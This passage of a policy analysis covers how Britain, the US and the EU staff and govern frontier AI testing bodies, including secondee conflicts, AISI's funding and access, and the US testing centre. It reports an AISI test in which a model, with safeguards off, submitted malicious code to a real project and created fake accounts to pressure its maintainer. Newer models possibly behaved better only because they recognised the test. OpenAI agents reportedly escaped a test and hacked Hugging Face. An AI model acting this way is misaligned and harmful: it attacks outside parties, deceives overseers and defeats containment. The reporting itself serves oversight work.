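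Clifford agreed to stay until 6 November while the government looked for a successor, under stricter terms. During that time, ARIA could not agree any partnerships with Anthropic, and it had to report to the department every two weeks on how it was using the safeguards. Clifford also had to consider whether Anthropic's public positions conflicted with his duties. McDonald expressed confidence in these terms but ordered a review of how the department manages conflicts of interest. His reply gave no example of a conflict too serious for recusal to resolve.

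Nothing published shows that Clifford misused his position, but the arrangement itself was a problem. The chair of an agency with so much AI-related work would have had to recuse himself often, and outsiders could not check whether he did so often enough. Officials had more than a month to see this and approved the arrangement anyway. A secondee also works for two organisations, but normally advises a team rather than leading a public body, so recusal is more practical. The secondee's conflict is also less visible, so a committee chair is unlikely to write a letter about it.

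### British rules on jobs after government

The Business Appointment Rules govern which jobs British officials can take when they leave. On 13 October 2025, the government closed the Advisory Committee on Business Appointments and passed its work on senior officials to the Civil Service Commission and its work on former ministers to the prime minister's adviser on ministerial standards, according to Thomas-Symonds (2025), the minister responsible. Ministers who seriously breach the rules may now have to repay their severance money. The Commission also audits departments' decisions about more junior officials.

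How the rules apply depends on rank, as the Cabinet Office's *Business Appointment Rules for Crown Servants* sets out.

| Last post | How long the rules apply | Who decides | Usual restrictions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Permanent secretary | Two years | Prime minister, on the Commission's advice | At least three months' wait and a two-year lobbying ban |
| Director general | Two years | Prime minister, on the Commission's advice | Two-year lobbying ban |
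| Director or deputy director | Two years | The department | Depends on the case |
| Below deputy director | Normally one year | The department | Depends on the case |

Directors and below need permission only in certain cases, such as when they have recently dealt with the new employer in their official role or had access to its competitors' commercial secrets. Someone who tests frontier models for the government and then joins a developer would probably meet both conditions. The department can then impose a waiting period, sometimes paid, or bar the person from certain work. The Cabinet Office also expects former officials not to work in a sector for which they had regulatory or commercial responsibility, although it allows exceptions.

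However, the rules are most lenient when secondees return to their old job, which is also when the risk is greatest. Government Digital and Data told employers in 2024 that these secondees don't normally need to apply, because the secondment agreement should already have dealt with any risks. The Cabinet Office also counts a return to a former profession as a mitigating factor, reasoning that such people had their expertise before they joined. This reasoning doesn't cover what they learned about ministers' plans while in government.

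Enforcement is weak for everyone. Allott's *Cabinet Office 'should explore sanctions' for breaches of Business Appointment Rules* (2026) reports that the government's own Ethics and Integrity Commission criticised the lack of meaningful sanctions in July 2026. The commission recommended exploring penalties, including for the new employer, and publishing a list of people and companies that seriously break the rules, but warned that a harsher system could put talented people off public service. When the reform began, Transparency International UK argued that it still relied on people behaving well and that the rules needed legal force. Civil Service World's *Civil Service Commission launches consultation on changes to revolving-doors rules* (2026) reports that the consultation began in June 2026.

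Penalties for employers look like the most promising of these ideas for AI. A fine would do little to deter a researcher whose company could reimburse it. A company that depends on government contracts or goodwill has more reason to avoid a public finding against it.

### Which safeguards suit a secondee

Recusal works when a secondee's conflict of interest is narrow. A secondee from a chip designer could advise on model testing and stand aside when the team discusses chips. Recusal works badly when an employee of a frontier AI developer joins a government's frontier AI team, because the employer has an interest in nearly everything the team does.

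Divestment, or selling the shares, removes only one of the secondee's conflicts of interest. The secondee still has a salary, colleagues and a career at the company, and may receive new shares after returning. Selling can also be expensive, particularly if the company's shares don't trade publicly. The United States reduces the cost by letting officials who must sell postpone the capital gains tax. For a one-year secondment, it would be simpler to pause the vesting of options and keep the secondee away from decisions that could move the share price.

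A cooling-off period makes sense for officials who resign, but a secondee is supposed to go straight back to the company. A ministry could instead restrict what the secondee does there for the next year, for example by ruling out lobbying and any work on the company's response to a policy the secondee helped with. The company would have to agree to this before the secondment starts, while the ministry can still refuse the secondment.

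Limiting what secondees work on is the most effective safeguard, because it prevents conflicts of interest instead of managing them. An engineer on loan could build testing tools, help design a training exercise or teach officials how companies run evaluations, but should not review the employer's safety case, draft rules that bind it or investigate its incidents. The engineer should also have no access to rival companies' work. Developers give AISI access to unreleased models, and they would have good reason to stop if a competitor's employee could see them. People who resign from a company to join AISI permanently, as some have, pose less of a problem because they no longer answer to the company.

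These limits rule out some of the most valuable work secondees could do. A ministry that needs someone to judge a developer's safety case could instead borrow a safety engineer from aviation or an academic who studies evaluations. Neither would know as much about the newest models as a secondee from an AI company, but the reviewers of Google DeepMind's safety case found important gaps by reading the argument closely and asking what its terms meant.

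## The United Kingdom's AI Security Institute

A government can employ its own engineers instead of depending on borrowed ones, and Britain has done so on an unusual scale through the AI Security Institute (AISI). Bloomberg calls AISI the world's best-funded government-backed AI body (cited in Stan, 2026, *White House wants US review before UK AI Security Institute tests*). AISI tests frontier models, advises ministers on the results and helps developers fix the weaknesses it finds, but it has no legal power over those developers.

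### Money, staff and legal position

AISI grew out of the Frontier AI Taskforce, a small team the government set up in 2023 with an initial £100 million. In November 2023, when Britain hosted the first global AI safety summit at Bletchley Park, Rishi Sunak's Conservative government turned the taskforce into the AI Safety Institute. By May 2024 it had more than 30 researchers and had announced an office in San Francisco, according to its *Fourth progress report*. The institute's first published test results covered cyber attacks, chemistry and biology, safeguards, and autonomous systems.

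The AI Security Institute (AISI) had over 100 technical staff and £66 million a year by June 2026, according to its own description. It had also started to study whether AI systems behave as intended (alignment), how to supervise systems that may not (control), and how AI might manipulate people. It had over £15 million in grants for outside researchers, and priority access to national computing facilities worth more than £1.5 billion. AISI shares those facilities with other users, so the £1.5 billion reflects their scale rather than AISI's spending.

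More money came in the Budget of 28 October 2026. The government says the Budget put another £500 million into testing frontier AI, AI-powered cyber defences, and protecting schools, hospitals and councils. AISI's own part of the package was £120 million, according to Ingham (2026), in *Healey to unveil AI package with £100m biosecurity lab in Budget*. If all of that counts towards the £500 million, AISI's share is 24%. The sum equals about 22 months of its existing budget, but how much difference it makes depends on how many years it has to last. Spread over three years, it would raise AISI's annual funding by about 60%. (The figure of over £700 million in Koopman (2026), in *Budget 2026*, also includes support for British technology companies.)

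AISI has survived two changes of prime minister. It kept its main task and grew after Labour won the 2024 election, and its funding rose again after Andy Burnham replaced the previous Labour prime minister in July 2026. Burnham has publicly credited Sunak with founding it. Few American programmes for hiring technologists have had such support from both main parties.

AISI's legal position is much weaker than its budget suggests. It is a directorate of a ministry and has no separate legal existence, so ministers could merge it with another team, change its remit or close it without new legislation. They renamed it in February 2025 and have since reorganised the departments around it. At the end of November 2026, AISI's website still placed it in DSIT, while the AI minister worked for the Cabinet Office and a new Department for Business, Innovation, Science and Trade.

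### How a test becomes advice

AISI's April 2026 test of Mythos Preview is a good example of how its staff turn technical work into oversight.

The first step is to get the model. Companies voluntarily give AISI access to many frontier models before release. Early access matters because ministers want advice quickly. They wrote to business leaders eight days after Anthropic announced Mythos Preview, and a team that had started negotiating for access only at the announcement would probably have had nothing to tell them by then.

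AISI then needs a test that is hard enough to be informative. Building a simulated network like the one in the Mythos test takes far longer than running a model on it, so AISI has to do most of the design work before the model arrives. Reusing a test also lets AISI compare models. Without results for the earlier models, it could not have told ministers that Mythos was the most capable attacker it had tested.

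AISI then runs the test with its Inspect software, which gives a model a set of tasks and tools, records each action and scores the outcome. AI agents can succeed on one attempt and fail on the next, so the testers repeat the task. Mythos Preview completed the attack in three of its ten attempts, but ten attempts are too few to estimate its success rate precisely. A standard 95% confidence interval for that rate runs from about 7% to 65%.

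Developers use AISI's results to strengthen their safeguards, and government experts, including those at the National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), use them to prepare for new threats, according to the UK government's *AI Security Institute Frontier AI Trends Report factsheet*. In April two ministers also included the results in a letter, but left out the caveat about the undefended network. The head of the NCSC published a separate letter in the Financial Times urging organisations to improve their basic security, according to techUK's *Government issues open letter to business leaders outlining AI cyber threats* (2026).

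Publication is the last step, and AISI does not publish everything. It published the Mythos result along with its limitations, so outsiders could check how far the ministers' warning went beyond the evidence. AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report*, its first public analysis of how models were changing over time, appeared only after two years of testing. Some delay is reasonable, since a detailed account of how to defeat a model's safeguards would help criminals too. But outsiders and most MPs can't judge work they never see.

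AISI has also shared some of its methods. *Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act* (Cavanaugh and Camilleri, 2026) reports that several other national institutes and independent evaluators use Inspect. In June 2026, AISI began to release more of the software behind its evaluations. This helps other countries, and it also helps AISI retain expertise when staff leave, because a successor can run a documented, widely used test more easily than one that only its author understands.

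### What a developer can refuse

Voluntary access has advantages. AISI says its collaborations give it privileged access to companies' development approaches, as well as to finished models, and let it support the companies' safety decisions. A company can also agree to this in a conversation, long before anyone could write a law defining which models and documents it must share.

A developer can also refuse to cooperate. *Guardrails for growth* (2026), a report by MPs on the Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee, points out that voluntary cooperation does not guarantee that a company will provide access to a model before release, disclose incidents, or act when AISI's assessment is worse than its own. If AISI finds that a safeguard is weak, the developer still decides whether to delay the launch.

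In September 2026 AISI lost access to some of the models it most wanted to test. Anthropic withheld Mythos 5.1, which it said was available only to a set of US organisations. *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models* (Kelly, 2026) reports that this was the second time in a month that Anthropic had declined to submit a model. On 24 September Politico reported that the White House had asked OpenAI and Anthropic to keep new models from AISI until the US government had tested them. A US official said the aim was to secure American systems before sharing the models with partners. Burnham had met President Trump in New York two days before the report.

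The Trump administration reversed its request in October, 17 days after the Politico story, according to a Telegraph report carried by Reuters in The Straits Times' *US reverses course on Britain's testing of AI models* (2026). Cavanaugh and Camilleri conclude that AISI can no longer take privileged access for granted, which seems right. The episode also showed that AISI's access depends on more than the companies' goodwill, since a developer willing to share a model may still hold it back if its own government asks it to.

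If a developer had released a dangerous model during the seventeen-day interruption, AISI would have had to start testing it at the same time as everyone else. But the interruption ended quickly, and AISI kept its staff, tests and computing power throughout. A government without any of these would have gained little from regaining access.

### The letter of 29 November

On 29 November 2026, AISI's directors, Henry de Zoete and Nate Burnikell, sent Burnham a four-page letter about the growing risks of AI. The next day he read two passages from it to the Liaison Committee, a group of senior MPs who question the prime minister. The MP who had asked him about AI published the transcript in *Today’s AI debate with Andy Burnham* (Byrne, 2026).

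In the first passage, the directors wrote that companies were using AI to build their next models and that there was evidence this was speeding up development. They called it "highly uncertain" how far this would go, with one possibility being recursive self-improvement, in which AI builds more capable AI without human involvement. In the second, they wrote that they believed, though with high uncertainty, that AI "could advance faster than the ability to oversee and control" it. They also warned that current safety techniques had significant limitations and that there was no reliable evidence they would be adequate for much more capable systems, Reuters reported in The Straits Times' *Britain's Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action* (2026).

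Burnham read out the caveats, so they were conveyed better than they had been in April. He added that recursive self-improvement seemed to have come "a lot closer in recent months". Reuters attributed this comment to the letter, but the transcript shows it was Burnham's own.

Burnham announced several decisions the same day, which the Prime Minister's Office's *We need to draw a line in the sand* (2026) sets out. He created a Cabinet committee on AI, which he will chair. He promised to seek a "Manchester Compact" on AI safety during Britain's presidency of the G20 in 2027, based on four principles:

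- AI does what people want, and they can tell when it is going wrong and step in.
- Developers are open about risks and quick to report incidents.
- Independent experts can check how developers manage those risks.
- AI serves the public good, and bad actors can't get hold of it.

AISI was to publish details of new international standards before the next G20 meeting, in Miami, and Burnham offered the institute's expertise to other countries. He also ordered a review of cyber defences across government after an attack on the Department for Work and Pensions.

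The letter probably caused less of this than the dates suggest. A prime minister is unlikely to design a Cabinet committee and a diplomatic campaign overnight, and Burnham had said in September that AI would be at the top of Britain's G20 agenda. He had spoken to the heads of Anthropic and Google DeepMind on Saturday, the day before the letter arrived. He told the committee that AISI, those conversations and other leaders had prompted his intervention. The attack on the DWP, which he believed AI had assisted, had happened only the week before.

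The letter is better understood as a written record of advice that AISI had been giving the prime minister for some time. It still shows more clearly than the April letter that AISI's advice is used in decisions. The prime minister named AISI as a source, quoted its judgement, including the uncertainty, and gave it more work. However, he did not announce any power for AISI to demand a model. His office said he had "asked" companies to be transparent and was "offering" them independent evaluation.

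### Who left, and what carried on

AISI lost two of its most prominent technical leaders in 2026. Geoffrey Irving, its chief scientist, left with several alignment researchers to found a non-profit, first called Sequent and later Resolution. Irving had previously worked at OpenAI and Google DeepMind.

Jade Leung, who had been AISI's chief technology officer since 2024 and was the prime minister's adviser on AI, gave up her full-time posts at the end of September. The Cabinet Office's *Dr Jade Leung appointed Vice-Chair of the AI Security Institute* (2026) attributes the change to personal circumstances. She became AISI's vice-chair and a security adviser to the government's AI Taskforce, and took a part-time fellowship at Stanford University's Hoover Institution. The government said it would appoint a new adviser to the prime minister in due course.

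Leung's two jobs had made her a direct link between AISI's researchers and the prime minister. Such a link is useful while it lasts, but it resembles the single gatekeeper that Cohen and Levinthal warn about. The November letter shows that AISI's advice still reached Burnham after Leung stepped back. This is some evidence that the link did not depend on her alone, though she remained an adviser and had left the full-time posts only two months earlier.

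AISI has also had at least three directors in about two years. Oliver Ilott was director when it marked its first anniversary in 2024. By June 2026 Adam Beaumont, formerly chief AI officer at the intelligence agency GCHQ, was interim director, and by early September de Zoete had replaced him.

There seems to be no public figure for turnover among the rest of the staff. The growth from 30 researchers to more than 100 doesn't show how many left, because an organisation can grow while losing many of its experienced people. AISI could publish how many technical staff leave each year and how long they had stayed. These figures will matter more in 2027, when the 24-month appointments of its 2025 senior recruits begin to end.

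AISI's publications show that its cyber work and at least some of its alignment work continued. In May and June 2026 it published work on cyber attacks, on whether AI will become harder to oversee, and on whether AI systems admit to being AI when users ask. In October it set out the safety practices it thought developers most urgently needed, and published an investigation into why a model had misbehaved in one of its own tests. It is harder to tell what stopped, because organisations announce new projects more readily than abandoned ones, and a list of publications doesn't show the research that Irving's group would have done at AISI.

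The departures may also be a smaller loss to the public than to AISI. Researchers who leave for a non-profit can keep studying alignment and may publish more freely. But they lose AISI's access to models before release, unless developers separately agree to provide it, and ministers can't call on them at short notice.

### The July 2026 test

One of AISI's tests went wrong in July 2026, when Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 submitted malicious code to a real software project and created fake accounts to pressure its maintainer. AISI's account, *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident* (2026), reports that no harm resulted.

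The test ran with the model's cyber safeguards off and its internet access on. Testers often have good reason to switch off safeguards, to learn what the underlying model can do if someone gets past them, and internet access can make a test more realistic. But the combination is dangerous because it leaves little to stop a capable model from attacking someone outside the test.

AISI then replayed the scenario to find out why the model had attacked. Telling the model that the target was a real, unrelated person did not reduce how often it attacked. When researchers asked it separately, it often answered that such an attack would be harmful, so ignorance of the harm doesn't explain the behaviour very well. Newer Claude models attacked less often, but they also remarked more often that they were in a test, so they may have improved or just become better at recognising tests. In its own published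 assessment, Anthropic called the original conduct "a severe form of dishonesty".

AISI's own containment measures failed, so critics can fairly ask why anyone should trust it to judge developers' measures. The best reply is that AISI investigated the failure and published results unflattering to both the model and itself, which is roughly what governments want developers to do after an incident. But AISI and Anthropic were both involved in the incident, so neither was a disinterested investigator. After future failures, a government could ask a separate body to examine the tester, as it would after an accident in most dangerous industries.

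### Closeness to developers and a narrow remit

AISI depends on AI companies for access to their models and has hired some of its most senior people from them, including Leung, who led OpenAI's governance team. Working closely with developers helps AISI learn how they build models, but a tester that criticises a company harshly may worry about losing access to its next model. AISI also tests safeguards that it has helped companies improve. An official who has spent weeks helping to strengthen a safeguard may be slower to judge it inadequate.

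AISI's defenders can point to its publications. It reported that Mythos 5 had attacked a real project, and its directors told the prime minister that current safety techniques had significant limitations. Neither suggests that AISI is afraid to say unwelcome things. But Anthropic agreed that Mythos 5's behaviour was serious, and Burnham said that people in the leading laboratories were becoming worried about the pace of AI. A published finding that a developer disputed would be better evidence of independence, but a clear public case is hard to find.

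Another complaint is that AISI ignores much of the harm AI does. When the government renamed the institute in 2025, it said AISI would not focus on bias or freedom of speech. The Joint Committee on Human Rights' *Human Rights and the Regulation of AI* (2026) describes harms that fall largely outside AISI's work, such as sexualised deepfakes of women and girls, and profiling that disproportionately affects Black and minority ethnic prisoners. Many regulators deal with some of these harms, but the committee found that no single body coordinates the regulators.

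Someone should do that work, but not necessarily AISI. Testing whether a model can attack a network and deciding whether a prison has treated someone unfairly take different skills, and the second also needs legal authority over the prison. A wider remit would spread AISI's 100 or so technical staff more thinly. Cavanaugh and Camilleri warn against overstretching them and would keep AISI out of public-sector AI deployment and research funding. But they also want it to take on new work, such as helping to set requirements for private firms that check AI systems and studying ways to trace what AI agents do. They argue, probably rightly, that this would make AISI useful even when companies withhold their models, but it would also take researchers away from the testing that only AISI can do for ministers.

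### Should AISI have legal powers?

Labour promised in its 2024 manifesto to introduce "binding regulation" for the few companies that develop the most powerful models, as Ritchie notes in *Burnham should regulate AI at the model level*. ControlAI, a campaign group, says the government later promised to make AISI a statutory body. In July 2025 an MP asked whether the government planned to give AISI statutory powers. According to Parallel Parliament's *AI Security Institute* (2025), the minister, Feryal Clark, did not answer yes or no, but replied that existing regulators should govern most AI systems at the point of use. By November 2026 Britain still had no legislative framework for frontier AI safety.

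Participants in the debate often conflate three changes that a government could make separately. Parliament could establish AISI permanently in law, with its own duties and a protected remit. It could give AISI, or ministers acting on its advice, the right to demand models and documents. Or it could make AISI a regulator that sets rules and punishes companies for breaking them. ControlAI wants the third, a regulator with authority to enforce safety standards.

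Permanent legal status is the easiest change to defend because it would not require companies to do anything, and it would make AISI harder to close quietly. It could also clarify AISI's duties to Parliament. In July 2026 the Commons Business and Trade Committee asked to meet AISI. The committee's chair complained in *Business and Trade Committee meeting* (Byrne, 2026) that the request went unconfirmed for almost two months and that AISI then proposed a date when MPs would be away. AISI did give evidence on 13 October. Legal status would reduce AISI's flexibility somewhat, since AISI has often changed its research areas and would not want Parliament to write a list of them into law.

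The right to demand access is more contentious. Its supporters can cite the loss of access in September and a July incident, separate from AISI's failed test, in which OpenAI agents escaped the limits of a test and hacked Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models. The chair of the House of Commons Science, Innovation and Technology Committee responded to the hack by asking the government whether voluntary commitments were still enough. *Guardrails for growth*, written by MPs, lists ten gaps in Britain's rules, including the lack of statutory access, mandatory incident reporting and any power to halt a deployment.

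However, the September case offers only limited support for a British law, because Mythos 5.1 was available only to American organisations. A law requiring testing before a model's release in Britain would not have applied to it. A broader law covering models that stay abroad would be very hard to enforce against an American company whose own government had told it to wait. A right of access would work best for models that go on sale in Britain, and for Google DeepMind, which is based in London.

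Companies might also become less candid if AISI could use their answers against them. They now tell AISI things that no law requires them to disclose, and they might start sending lawyers instead of engineers. AISI itself seems to prefer cooperation. Its *Towards technical best practice for frontier AI development* (2026) says that AISI is not seeking to mandate requirements, but wants to help industry develop practices that might later inform formal standards. AISI is hardly neutral on this question, because its access depends on staying on good terms with developers. The present arrangement does not guarantee candour either, because companies can withdraw at any time, which gives them some leverage over AISI.

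Keeping the tester separate from the enforcer would reduce this problem. AISI could have a legal right to test models released in Britain and a duty to report its findings, while another regulator decided whether to delay a release or impose a fine. Companies would still be somewhat cautious, because a bad result could reach the regulator. But AISI's researchers could spend their time on tests instead of legal cases, and a developer could no longer avoid an unwelcome result by declining to take part. The regulator would need its own technical staff to understand AISI's reports.

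## The US testing centre and the EU AI Office

AISI has money and access to the prime minister, but no power over developers. America's testing centre does similar work on about an eighth of AISI's budget, and it lost two directors between April and July 2026. The EU AI Office has fewer political backers but much stronger legal powers, because it belongs to a regulator that can demand documents from developers, test their models and fine them.

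### A safety institute renamed twice

The US Commerce Department created the AI Safety Institute in November 2023, at President Biden's direction, and placed it inside NIST. OpenAI and Anthropic signed testing agreements with it in 2024. Its first director, Elizabeth Kelly, left in February 2025, soon after President Trump returned to office. Around that time, NIST staff were preparing for the loss of 497 jobs, according to the article *US AI Safety Institute will be gutted, Axios reports*.

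In June 2025 the commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, renamed the institute the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). According to Mitchell (2026), in *Trump Admin Changes Plan to Tap Former Anthropic Researcher*, Lutnick said that others had used national security as a pretext for censorship and regulation, and that innovators would no longer face such limits. The centre continued to test models. It published evaluations of models from the Chinese company DeepSeek in September 2025 and May 2026, and reported serious security weaknesses in them.

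By October 2026 the centre had a new name, the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI). "Super intelligence" is President Trump's preferred term for AI in general, and it is now also the title of NIST's web page on AI, last edited on 30 September. The centre's job has changed less. In 2025 NIST described it as industry's main point of contact in government for testing and research on commercial AI systems, and NIST's current page, *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)*, has the same sentence with "SI" in place of "AI". The centre is to concentrate on "demonstrable risks" such as cyber attacks and biological and chemical weapons, assess foreign models, and guard American technology against burdensome regulation abroad.

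For fiscal year 2026, Congress gave the centre up to $10 million, according to Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026). ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026), an Associated Press story, calls the centre "tiny" and says AISI's budget is about eight times larger. There seems to be no official headcount, but the budget limits how many people the centre can employ. If each employee cost $250,000 a year in salary, benefits and overheads, $10 million would pay for 40 people and leave nothing for computing. AISI has more than 100 technical staff.

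### Burns and Fall

In April 2026 the Commerce Department chose Collin Burns, a former OpenAI and Anthropic researcher, to run the centre, then dropped him within days. Mitchell's sources said he was still going through onboarding when he was dropped, but Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* (2026) says he was pushed out after four days in the job.

The reason is also in dispute. MeriTalk's *CAISI Director Chris Fall Stepping Down* cites a Washington Post report that officials asked Burns to resign after the White House realised he had worked for Anthropic. A Commerce official told Mitchell only that the department had decided to go in a different direction. The Post's account fits the politics of the time, since Anthropic had refused the Pentagon unrestricted use of its models and the defence secretary had declared the company a supply chain risk.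 If the Post is right, the White House learned that the new head of AI testing had worked for Anthropic only after Commerce had picked him, so the two were coordinating badly.

Burns would have had a real conflict of interest, since the centre tests Anthropic's models. But AISI has recruited senior people from OpenAI and Google DeepMind, and a testing body that rules out former employees of AI companies loses many of the people who know how to test a frontier model. Other researchers at those companies may also have been discouraged from applying.

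Burns's replacement, Chris Fall, had directed the Energy Department's Office of Science in the first Trump administration, a job that gave him more experience of managing research than of testing AI. Fall resigned on 20 July, after three months. Quartz (2026) reported that the Commerce Department gave no reason. A Commerce official told Axios (*Scoop*, 2026) that the appointment had always been temporary, although the department's April statement, as quoted by Mitchell, called Fall simply "the next Director". The director of NIST, Arvind Raman, a former engineering dean who had started three weeks earlier, took over as acting head. The department expected to name a successor "in the coming weeks". Sixteen weeks later it had not named one, and Raman was still running both the centre and the rest of NIST.

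### More work, and a smaller role

In May the centre signed testing agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI, and announced that it had renegotiated its earlier ones with OpenAI and Anthropic. Axios reported that the agreements cover tests before and after release, as well as joint research. In principle, they gave a small office access to the unreleased models of five leading American developers.

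On 2 June President Trump signed an executive order that gave the lead to other agencies. *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026) gave the Treasury, the National Security Agency (NSA) and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) 60 days to build a classified process for measuring how well models can carry out cyber attacks, with a threshold above which a model becomes a "covered frontier model". In the same 60 days, they had to design a voluntary framework under which developers would give the government access to such models for up to 30 days before releasing them to other trusted partners. The NSA's director decides which models are over the threshold. The three agencies must consult several offices, including Commerce, through NIST, but the order does not mention the centre. The Center for AI Safety's *Anthropic Releases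 Fable, the US Government Restricts it* cites reports that some officials had pushed to put such work under the traditional national security agencies.

A decent argument for that choice is that the NSA knows more about real cyber attacks than a standards institute does, and a detailed account of what a model can break into is worth keeping secret. But the work also takes people who understand models, because setting a threshold means deciding which test results would signal danger, and then revising the tests as models become too capable for them. Thirty days is also short for a team that, unlike AISI, does not have its tests ready before a model arrives. The order's only provision on recruitment was an instruction to OPM to expand the cybersecurity branch of the early-career Tech Force.

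A week after the order, the Wall Street Journal reported that officials had told the centre to stop publishing its evaluations. Gizmodo's *White House Defangs AI-Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time* describes this as a pause while the government carried out the order. NIST's page lists an assessment of GLM-5.2, a Chinese model released on 16 June, so the pause was not quite total. But in November the Associated Press was still reporting that the centre had stopped publishing its research.

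Republican senator Ted Budd made one of the first objections in a letter of 26 June, which asked the White House to let the centre publish where possible (Office of Senator Budd, 2026). He said open findings help other researchers and had warned American businesses about weaknesses in Chinese models. The centre may also lose staff because of the pause, since it can no longer offer researchers the freedom to publish that helps AISI compete with company pay.

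### Who could judge Fable 5?

The government made its first big decision about a frontier model ten days after the order. On 12 June, the Commerce Department's export control bureau told Anthropic to cut off every foreign national's access to Mythos 5 and its public version, Fable 5. The ban covered Anthropic's own foreign employees (Sobhan, 2026, *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models*), and both models went offline. Amazon had told the government about a way round the safeguards meant to stop Fable 5 from helping attackers find software weaknesses.

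Judging that report was a technical job. Someone had to reproduce the method, see how much it let an attacker do, and compare this with what attackers could already do using other models. It is unclear whether anyone in government did so before the ban. The Cato Institute (2026), a libertarian think tank, writes that the justification rested on verbal evidence, with no report of an expert-led evaluation, and that Anthropic claimed officials had earlier assured it that the model was safe. The lack of a report is weak evidence that no evaluation took place, since the centre was by then under orders not to publish. Those orders also left outsiders unable to tell whether the decision was based on testing.

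The people who made the decision were not technical. Axios' *Inside the White House's AI power center* (2026) reports that Lutnick signed the letter to Anthropic and that Amazon had taken its concerns to the treasury secretary, Scott Bessent. Fall and the national cyber director, Sean Cairncross, were each holding technical meetings in Washington. Cairncross thought the Treasury had become too involved, and Bessent thought Cairncross was too slow. Meanwhile, the White House was losing advisers who knew the field. David Sacks had stepped back, and Sriram Krishnan and Cairncross's head of policy were about to leave.

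The agencies that the June order put in charge also had problems with staffing or expertise. The Brennan Center's *Trump's Chaotic AI and Cybersecurity Policy* (2026) says the administration had cut CISA's staff by a third and forced out nearly all its senior career officials. The NSA had kept most of its staff but lost leaders in a political purge, and the Treasury understood threats to banks but not AI risks in general. The Brennan Center often criticizes the administration, but Axios's account does not contradict it on this point.

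The centre probably had the most relevant skill, and it was involved before the models came back. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* says that a new filter blocked the reported technique in over 99% of cases. It also says that the centre's researchers tested the old and new safeguards and agreed that they were "extraordinarily strong". The Commerce Department lifted the ban on 30 June.

If the centre thought the *old* safeguards were extraordinarily strong, it is hard to see why Commerce had to act so suddenly on 12 June. Perhaps nobody had asked the centre by then, or perhaps its researchers thought the safeguards were strong overall but the gap was serious. The public can't tell, because it knows the centre's verdict only from the company the centre was testing.

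The demand for this kind of judgement has grown since. OpenAI limited GPT-5.6 to vetted partners at the government's request. *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*, from the Center for American Progress, reports that the administration finished its access framework in early August but did not publish it, and calls the framework voluntary in name only. *The Many Open Questions* (Conner, 2026) lists what remained unknown in October, including which models the framework covers and whether it stops developers from sharing models with foreign governments. AISI had by then learned from experience that developers might not share them. The framework's legal basis is weak. *Kicking the Tires* (Ball and Frazier, 2026), published a month before the order, argued that the administration had no authority to make vetting compulsory and should build on the voluntary tools that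 the centre and CISA already had.

### Closer to the White House

In October Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026) relayed a story in The Information that three of the centre's senior officials would move to the White House and report to Cairncross and Michael Kratsios, director of the Office of Science and Technology Policy. A White House official blamed the move on coordination problems with Commerce. A senior Commerce official said Lutnick had already invited Kratsios and Cairncross to help manage the centre six months earlier, at about the time of the Burns affair. In November two former officials told the Associated Press that the centre's staff had been asked to report informally to a White House office.

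Critics see politicisation and fear that the White House could soften or bury a finding that embarrassed an American company. The events of 2026 give them some grounds, because the centre lost a director, reportedly over a former employer, and then lost its freedom to publish. Informal reporting makes the problem worse because it leaves little record of who asked for what. Still, nobody has produced an example of the White House changing a finding.

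Others told the Associated Press that closeness to the president could bring the centre more prominence and perhaps more money. There is some basis for this. In June the centre sat two levels down in a department whose secretary was making decisions about Anthropic with other Cabinet members, and including a tester in those discussions might have slowed the decisions. AISI gained a good deal from having its chief technology officer advise the prime minister.

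But AISI had a large staff supporting that adviser and could publish. If three senior officials leave a centre with perhaps a few dozen people, the remaining testers lose their managers, and any new managers would have to join an office with no permanent director. The centre's added influence also depends on individuals. Sacks and Krishnan were the most influential AI advisers in the White House until both stepped away within a few months, and a centre that relies on Kratsios and Cairncross could lose their support as quickly. On the evidence so far, the critics have the better case, though the White House could weaken it considerably by letting the centre publish again.

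### The bill to put the centre into law

A bill in the House of Representatives, H.R. 9363, would establish the centre in law, so that it would no longer depend on who is commerce secretary. The version under consideration, the House Science Committee's *Amendment in the Nature of a Substitute to H.R. 9363* (2026), would place it within NIST as the Center for AI Security and Innovation, its fourth name. It would authorise $20 million a year from 2027 to 2032. An authorisation only permits the spending, so Congress would still have to approve the centre's budget each year.

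The bill's sponsor, Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, called $20 million "insufficient". He proposed an amendment to raise it to $100 million, somewhat more than AISI's £66 million, but withdrew it because, he said, nobody yet knew how much the centre needed. The committee's chairman also wanted a higher figure but did not want to endanger the bill.

Obernolte also withdrew an amendment on hiring. The bill lets the commerce secretary appoint "critical technical experts" outside the normal rules and pay them as much as the vice president's salary, well above the maximum of $195,200 offered for the centre's research scientist post. But it allows only 15 appointments. Fifteen experts at $300,000 each would cost $4.5 million, less than a quarter of the budget, so the centre would reach the limit long before it ran out of money. The limit is also loosely worded. It applies to appointments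 "under this subsection", which also contains the secretary's general power to hire staff for the centre. Obernolte evidently meant it to apply only to the experts, but a cautious personnel office could read it as covering other staff too.

The rest of the bill is meant to keep companies' trust in the centre. Testing would stay voluntary, and the centre would have no power to make or enforce rules. If a company gave the centre information, no government could use it to regulate that company's related activities. The director would be explicitly allowed to publish evaluations, but not required to. The director would also have a seat in any White House process on AI policy and could send assessments straight to the National Security Council. This would give the centre much of the influence that supporters of the October move hope for, without its staff having to move.

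The committee approved the bill unanimously on 25 June 2026. It still had to pass the full House and the Senate, and there is no sign that it had become law by November, when the centre still had $10 million in funding and the name the administration had given it. Obernolte is also working with a Democrat, Lori Trahan, on a broader package that would combine the centre with a ban on many state AI laws. Including the centre in that package could help the bill pass or make passage much harder. Even if the bill passes, the section that creates the centre would expire after five years.

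### A regulator with testers inside it

The European Commission, the EU's executive, set up the AI Office in early 2024 inside its digital department. Like the American centre, the office is part of a larger organisation rather than a separate legal entity, but unlike the centre, it has a law to enforce, the AI Act. The Act gives the Commission sole responsibility for supervising general-purpose AI models across the EU, and the office does that work.

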